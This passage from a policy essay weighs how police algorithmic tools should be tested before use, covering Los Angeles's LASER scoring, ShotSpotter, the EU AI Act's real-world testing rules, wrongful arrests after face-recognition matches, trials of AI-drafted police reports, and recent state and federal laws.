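A man on probation with a violent crime on his record and no recent contacts scores 10 (5 × 2 + 0). A man with none of the four factors reaches the same score after ten stops (5 × 0 + 10), which takes less than five months if an officer stops him every two weeks and each stop counts. After 20 stops, or about nine months, he matches someone with all four factors and no contacts.

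One officer described much the same plan to the sociologist Sarah Brayne. He said he would wait two weeks and stop a man again, because "It's one point for every police contact". Each police area had to keep at least 12 high scorers on its list, and officers sent them letters, knocked on their doors and checked on their parole or probation. High scores could lead to more contacts and still higher scores.

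The LASER program is a worst case. Analysts used arrest reports, investigative reports and records of street stops to choose whom to score. Staff told the city's inspector general that a "contact" was supposed to involve a gun, but the program's documents never defined the term. A reviewer could have fixed this before the program started by excluding stops that officers made on their own initiative. The inspector general later found the data too unreliable, and the program's goals too changeable, to tell whether LASER had worked.

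### Objections to the procedure

Jessica Eaglin, a law professor who admires Joh's article, wrote in Jotwell that she was not convinced a bioethical framework would change what police do, particularly for Black and brown communities. Science has long been used to subordinate people, and research rules often exist because marginalized people were abused. Eaglin still values the framing, because lawyers who think of these policing tools as technology can easily overlook scientific standards.

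Medical ethics suggests a partial answer to Eaglin's doubt. Researchers who take federal money have to follow the rules on human subjects whether or not they agree with the principles. Federal grants supported both LASER and the Strategic Subject List, so the government could make review a condition of police grants too. That condition wouldn't cover tools that cities buy with their own money.

Consent is harder because, unlike a patient who can decline a drug, one household can't opt out of microphones that cover the whole neighborhood. An elected council could consent for everyone, but a citywide majority might then approve burdens that fall on a few districts. Chicago's council wanted to keep ShotSpotter, so requiring its consent might well have prolonged a program that Joh thinks the city should have shelved. Federal rules allow some emergency medical research on patients who can't consent,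 such as people in cardiac arrest, if researchers first consult the community and publish their plans. Police could do both before a trial.

Joh's procedure depends on independent reviewers, but she acknowledges that many cities have no inspector general and that existing ones don't examine every experiment. Trials in small towns can also produce too little data to show whether a product works. VerBruggen notes that the researchers who evaluated ShotSpotter in Durham, North Carolina, declined to estimate its effect on gunshot injuries, because even a 10% fall, which they would have considered remarkable, would have been indistinguishable from normal variation. Some places with sensors average less than one shooting a month, so no local trial there could confirm or refute Joh's hypothesis. A state agency or a university could review a product once for many towns and pool their results. This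 would work better than asking thousands of departments to run their own experiments, but someone would have to organize and pay for it.

Review also takes time, and delay can lead to deaths. If the Crime Lab's estimate is right, delaying Chicago's system by six months would have led to about 42 more deaths, but if Topper and Ferrazares are right, the delay would have spared other people slower help in emergencies. Nobody knew the size of either effect in 2018, which is a good reason to start small and measure. A trial doesn't have to delay the whole program. A city that can't install sensors everywhere at once could draw lots to decide which eligible districts get them first, then compare those districts with the ones still waiting.

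### The European rule on real-world testing

The European Union's AI Act (2024) fills several of the gaps in Joh's procedure. Article 60 covers tests of high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions before they go on the market or into service. The provider must submit a testing plan to a public authority, which can approve or refuse it, although in some countries the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. A test can last up to six months and be extended once for six more. The authority can carry out inspections, and the provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The Act as adopted applies these provisions from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems, which are in a different chapter.

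Article 61 requires the subjects' informed consent, and they can withdraw at any time. Article 60 makes an exception for law enforcement where asking for consent would prevent the test. In that case neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the subjects, and the tester must delete their personal data afterward.

This is stricter than Joh's weighing of harms against benefits. Police testing a scoring system like LASER under the exception could calculate scores and check later whether they were accurate, but they couldn't use the scores to decide whom to stop. Such a test would protect the people on the list, but it couldn't show whether acting on the scores reduced violence, which Los Angeles wanted to know.

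The rule also wouldn't have covered Joh's example of gunshot detection. ShotSpotter was already on sale when Chicago bought it, and a system that locates noises doesn't clearly fit any of the law enforcement uses that the Act lists as high-risk. Joh worries mostly about departments trying finished products on their residents after buying them, which Article 60 doesn't cover.

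## Rival views on the pace of adoption, and the record since 2022

Joh's procedure would make police wait while reviewers decide whether a trial is worth its risks. ITIF worries about what the public loses by waiting. Its report quotes a presidential commission that complained in 1967 that more police departments could have had modern equipment 30 or 40 years earlier. ITIF expects wide adoption to help police solve more crimes and save lives. If it is right, some people die because of delay, though it doesn't estimate how many.

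ITIF cites Oakland, California, where ShotSpotter alerted police to more than 6,000 gunshots in 2020. Nobody had called the police about 91% of them, and ITIF says 101 surviving victims got medical help sooner because of the alerts. These figures come from a police memo, and they don't show how many of the 101 would otherwise have died. VerBruggen found that in Chicago, someone had nearly always called 911 as well.

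ITIF's argument about bias is stronger, because it compares the software with the officers who would otherwise make the decisions. ITIF says the most accurate face recognition algorithms showed "undetectable" bias in federal tests, so a department that bought one could make policing fairer. Joh's 2007 case for technology that limits officers' discretion rested on a similar idea. ITIF also opposes bans, because a department that gives up on a tool may later learn how to use it well.

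Like Joh, ITIF describes police as experimenting with new technology, but it thinks they need to do so to find out what works. It wants the Justice Department to test tools for bias, and it wants police departments to run pilot studies when they buy tools and conduct audits afterward. Joh's procedure could include all of this. But a police chief could ignore ITIF's advice on pilots, and the pilots would measure only whether a tool works and is worth the money. ITIF's proposal would not require anyone to ask whether residents should bear the risk of the trial.

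The Policing Project, a center at New York University's law school, wants elected legislatures to decide on police use of new technology. Under its model for state laws, *Our Framework*, police could not use a covered AI system without authorization. The department would first have to state its purpose for using the system, show that the system suits that purpose, and set out the expected benefits and costs. It would then monitor the system and stop using it if the benefits did not justify the costs.

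That is close to Joh's three stages, but it adds the enforcement she left out. A state authority could subpoena records, issue binding orders and award damages. If the state created a new agency for this, the state police, the public defender and civil rights groups would have seats on it. The framework also covers drones, robots and report-writing software, which fall outside Joh's term "algorithmic surveillance tool". But it has some large loopholes. A state could let police departments authorize specific tools themselves, and a department could get a waiver if the assessment would be an "insurmountable impediment" to critical operations.

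Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project also co-wrote a Brookings Institution commentary, *States can—and should—regulate AI in criminal justice*. In it, Bains, Chohlas-Wood and Kinsey (2026) say that most of these tools have never been independently validated. They accept that AI has benefits, such as DNA analysis that has solved cold cases, and warn against holding it back. Their best argument, which should appeal to ITIF too, is that if states made vendors prove their claims, small departments could adopt good products sooner and avoid paying for useless ones.

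*How To Deploy AI To Improve Policing in New York* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) applies similar ideas to the New York Police Department. Chohlas-Wood was the department's director of analytics ten years ago and thinks it has since fallen behind on AI. Because crime is falling, he would start with stalled reforms. AI could help draft rules for sending some 911 calls to mental health teams instead of police. The city would test these rules on old calls, then alongside live call-taking, before relying on them. AI could also pick out clips of good and bad conduct from body camera footage, which by 2019 was growing by about two years' worth of video every week.

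The 911 plan fits Joh's advice to look for ways to test a tool without exposing the public to it. Under the camera plan, most of the scrutiny falls on officers, so it would partly avoid Joh's complaint that heavily policed neighborhoods carry the burden of police trials. But residents also appear in the footage, and Chohlas-Wood admits that the department would have to convince them it wasn't a covert surveillance tool.

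New York's recent pilots have not been good models. The department announced a trial of body camera analysis in 2023 and has not published any results. It later tested weapon scanners in the subway for a month, after then-Mayor Eric Adams had called them "good technology". The scanners found 12 knives and no guns and produced 118 false alarms, so about nine in ten alerts were wrong. Still, the test was short and the city published the results. Chicago did not do the same in its first years with ShotSpotter.

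These proposals, none of which is a reply to Joh, all favor testing. They differ mainly over who can require it and what should happen before it begins.

### Arrests that began with a face match

Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, was in jail from July to December 2025 over bank thefts in Fargo, North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. According to her lawsuit, as reported in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), an investigator in neighboring West Fargo ran a face recognition search that returned her social media photo as a potential lead. A Fargo detective then requested a warrant, although the woman on the banks' surveillance video allegedly had a different build, facial features and tattoos.

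The investigator searched with a photo from a fake ID that the thief had used. At best, such a search finds the person in the photo, who may not be the person who used the ID, so even perfect software could have sent the police to the wrong woman.

Prosecutors dropped the charges after Lipps and her lawyer produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee. She says by then she had lost her home and her car. Tennessee held her for much of the six months over alleged probation violations from an unrelated case, so the match doesn't explain all of her detention. A North Dakota court then set a $100,000 bond that she couldn't pay. She is now suing Fargo and the detective for $10 million. Ratanpal (2026) reports in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* that the police at first denied doing anything wrong. In March 2026 the police chief admitted errors and apologized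 to the community, but not to Lipps.

The lawsuit alleges that Fargo police knew unsupervised use of face recognition could put an innocent person in jail and still failed to supervise it. If true, this comes close to the legal meaning of "reckless" that Joh relies on. But a review of Fargo's own technology trials might not have helped Lipps, because another department ran the search. The Policing Project's rules would have applied, because they treat acting on another agency's results as using the technology.

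The United States had 15 known wrongful arrests due to police reliance on facial recognition by June 2026, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026). Two months earlier, Yu and Wessler had listed 14 by name in *more than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*. Two of those 14 arrests took place each year from 2019 to 2024, except in 2020, when there was one, and three took place in 2025. The list is growing but doesn't show a sharp rise in wrongful arrests.

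The record for recent years is probably incomplete, because cases can take years to come out. Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma was arrested in June 2021 on Maryland warrants and spent six months in jail. The ACLU counted hers as the fourteenth case only in 2026. A bank investigator had emailed a picture of the suspect to a list of police and private investigators, and somebody on the list ran it through face recognition software. Police in two of the three counties involved heard only that the suspect had been "recognized". No police department was running a trial of the software that anyone could have reviewed.

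The count also doesn't measure how often face recognition leads police to the wrong person. That would require the number of searches or, better, the number of arrests that followed a match, and there is no national total for either. The number of searches is certainly large. Chohlas-Wood cites a report that by 2020 more than 40 members of the New York police had run over 11,000 searches on free trial accounts with a single company, Clearview AI. Fifteen wrongful arrests could therefore be a tiny fraction of all searches, but they could also be a small part of the true number of wrongful arrests, since police don't always tell the court, let alone the suspect, that they used the software. A fair comparison would also need the error rate of investigations that rely on witnesses alone.

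At least seven of the arrests followed a photo lineup that included the person the software had picked, as in Robert Williams's case in Detroit. Detroit no longer lets officers seek a warrant based on such a lineup, and Yu and Wessler say that Indiana has enacted a similar rule. Police elsewhere have had years to learn from the earlier cases, so the later ones are hard to excuse as early problems with a new technology.

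A written policy may not be enough. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, who says a detective had him arrested for check fraud in 2024 based only on a face match. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), his complaint says the department's policy already treated matches only as leads. The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Osorio isn't on Yu and Wessler's list, and Kentucky isn't among the states the ACLU named in June, so he would probably bring the count to 16. The detective denies wrongdoing, and no court has decided what happened.

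License plate reader errors can cause harm more quickly, because an officer may act on an alert within minutes. In February 2026 a camera in Sherwood, Arkansas, misread an SUV's plate, and officers held a couple at gunpoint while their six-week-old baby sat in the back seat. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) collects similar cases. The Policing Project suggests that officers confirm the plate number before making a stop, a check that takes seconds.

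### Do AI-written reports save time?

Police report-writing software is a good test of vendors' promises because the main one, saving time, is easy to measure. Axon says its Draft One software will cut the time officers spend writing reports by 50%. Techdirt reported in July 2026 that Axon's chief executive had also said it could "potentially free up 25% of an officer's time". Both figures can be right only if officers spend half their working time writing reports.

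Ian Adams and colleagues tested the claim in *No Man's Hand* (2024), a randomized trial in the patrol division of a medium-sized police department. The trial covered 85 officers and 755 reports, and the researchers registered their analysis plan in advance. The software did not significantly change how long reports took. An analysis of 6,084 reports from a full year also found no time saving. Officers still have to check and complete the draft, which may use up the time they save by not writing it.

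The trial covered one department using an early version of the product, and language models have improved a lot since 2024, so today's software may well save time. But Chohlas-Wood cited this trial when he compared Axon's claim with independent evidence in February 2026. Repeating it would take little extra work, since departments already record when officers start and finish their reports. It would also put residents at little extra risk if officers kept writing the official version themselves during the test.

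Speed is only one thing to measure. In Heber City, Utah, an AI-drafted report said that an officer had turned into a frog, apparently because the software had picked up a Disney film playing in the background. Any officer would catch that mistake. A wrong detail about who spoke first or where a suspect's hands were is more dangerous, because a tired officer could easily miss it. Chohlas-Wood also warns that a defense lawyer may question officers in court about a narrative they didn't write.

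EFF found in 2025 that Draft One did not keep the original draft, so defense lawyers and researchers cannot see what the software wrote and what the officer changed. That makes it difficult to hold anyone responsible for an error or to find out how often officers correct errors.

### Who decides

A 2021 California law requires police to get their local governing body's approval for policies on military equipment, including some robots. On November 29, 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police use robots to kill, as a last resort when lives were at risk. Police said they had no plans to put guns on robots but might attach explosives, as Dallas police had done in 2016. After a week of protest, the board barred the practice for the time being.

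San Francisco debated its rules in advance, as Joh had urged in *Policing Police Robots*. Without the state law, the public might never have heard of the policy. But the first vote shows that a legislature can consider a dangerous use in public and still approve it.

In March 2024 San Francisco voters loosened the city's limits on police surveillance by passing Proposition E. A 2019 ordinance had required police to get the Board of Supervisors' approval before using new surveillance technology. Proposition E lets them start using it, submit a policy within a year, and then continue unless the board passes an ordinance to stop them. This gives police the room to experiment that ITIF wants. For Joh it is nearly the worst design, because residents may live with a tool for a year before anyone outside the department has to review it. By then the police will have spent money and trained officers,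 which makes it harder for the board to reject the tool.

Proposition E also creates a difficulty for the Policing Project, which relies on democratic authorization. Voters approved tools that nobody had yet described to them. Such a vote satisfies the demand for public consent even though nobody has weighed a particular tool's benefits and risks.

Only a few state laws require testing before use. Washington's face recognition law, in force since 2021, and a similar 2022 Colorado law require agencies to test the software in operational conditions before they use it to make decisions with legal effects. A department that treats every match only as a lead could argue that it doesn't use the software to make such decisions. Yet Fargo police obtained the warrant for Lipps's arrest after a result that was supposed to be only a lead.

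Since 2022, Virginia has allowed its police to use only face recognition software that scored at least 98% true positives in a federal evaluation, with minimal differences between demographic groups. A true positive means the software finds a person who is in the database. The score doesn't measure how often the software offers an innocent lookalike when the culprit isn't in the database, so it is a weak safeguard against wrongful arrests. Virginia addresses that danger more directly by barring police from using a match to establish probable cause in a warrant application. Jones (2026), in *The Face of Criminality*, would regulate an earlier step through special warrants for face recognition.

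The newer laws on AI-written reports mostly require disclosure. California's, in force since January 2026, requires officers to state on the report that they used AI and departments to keep the first draft. Utah's requires officers to disclose their use of AI and certify that they checked the text. Neither law requires departments to find out beforehand whether the software is accurate or saves time, though California's requirement to keep first drafts preserves the evidence that a later evaluation would need.

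In *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*, Henderson (2026) reported in November that an Arizona judge had found no probable cause to hold a drunk-driving suspect after learning that the officer had used AI for the arrest report. If other judges react the same way, departments will have a strong reason to test the software before they rely on it, but guilty drivers could also go free because an officer used AI to write an accurate report.

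States can still tighten these rules. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that threatens states with lawsuits and the loss of federal funds over their AI laws, but it exempts laws on how state governments buy and use AI. Bains and colleagues conclude that states remain free to regulate their own police. They also want rules for the companies that develop the tools. The order does target rules of that kind, though they think its legal basis is weak. A state that wants the tools tested could avoid much of that dispute by forbidding police to buy untested products instead of forbidding companies to sell them.

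The main federal rule on testing AI, a memorandum the White House budget office issued in April 2025, covers federal agencies such as the FBI but not city police departments. It classes AI as "high-impact" when the output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety, and it presumes that many law enforcement uses qualify. Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess their likely impact, and keep monitoring them. They had a year to comply or stop using the systems, although officials can grant waivers.

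Joh's concern is with the pilot stage, and the memorandum exempts pilots from these requirements if they are limited in size and length and the agency tracks them centrally. The agency must still apply the safeguards where practicable and, where possible, notify the people involved and let them choose whether to take part. Joh's 2025 procedure doesn't include that choice.
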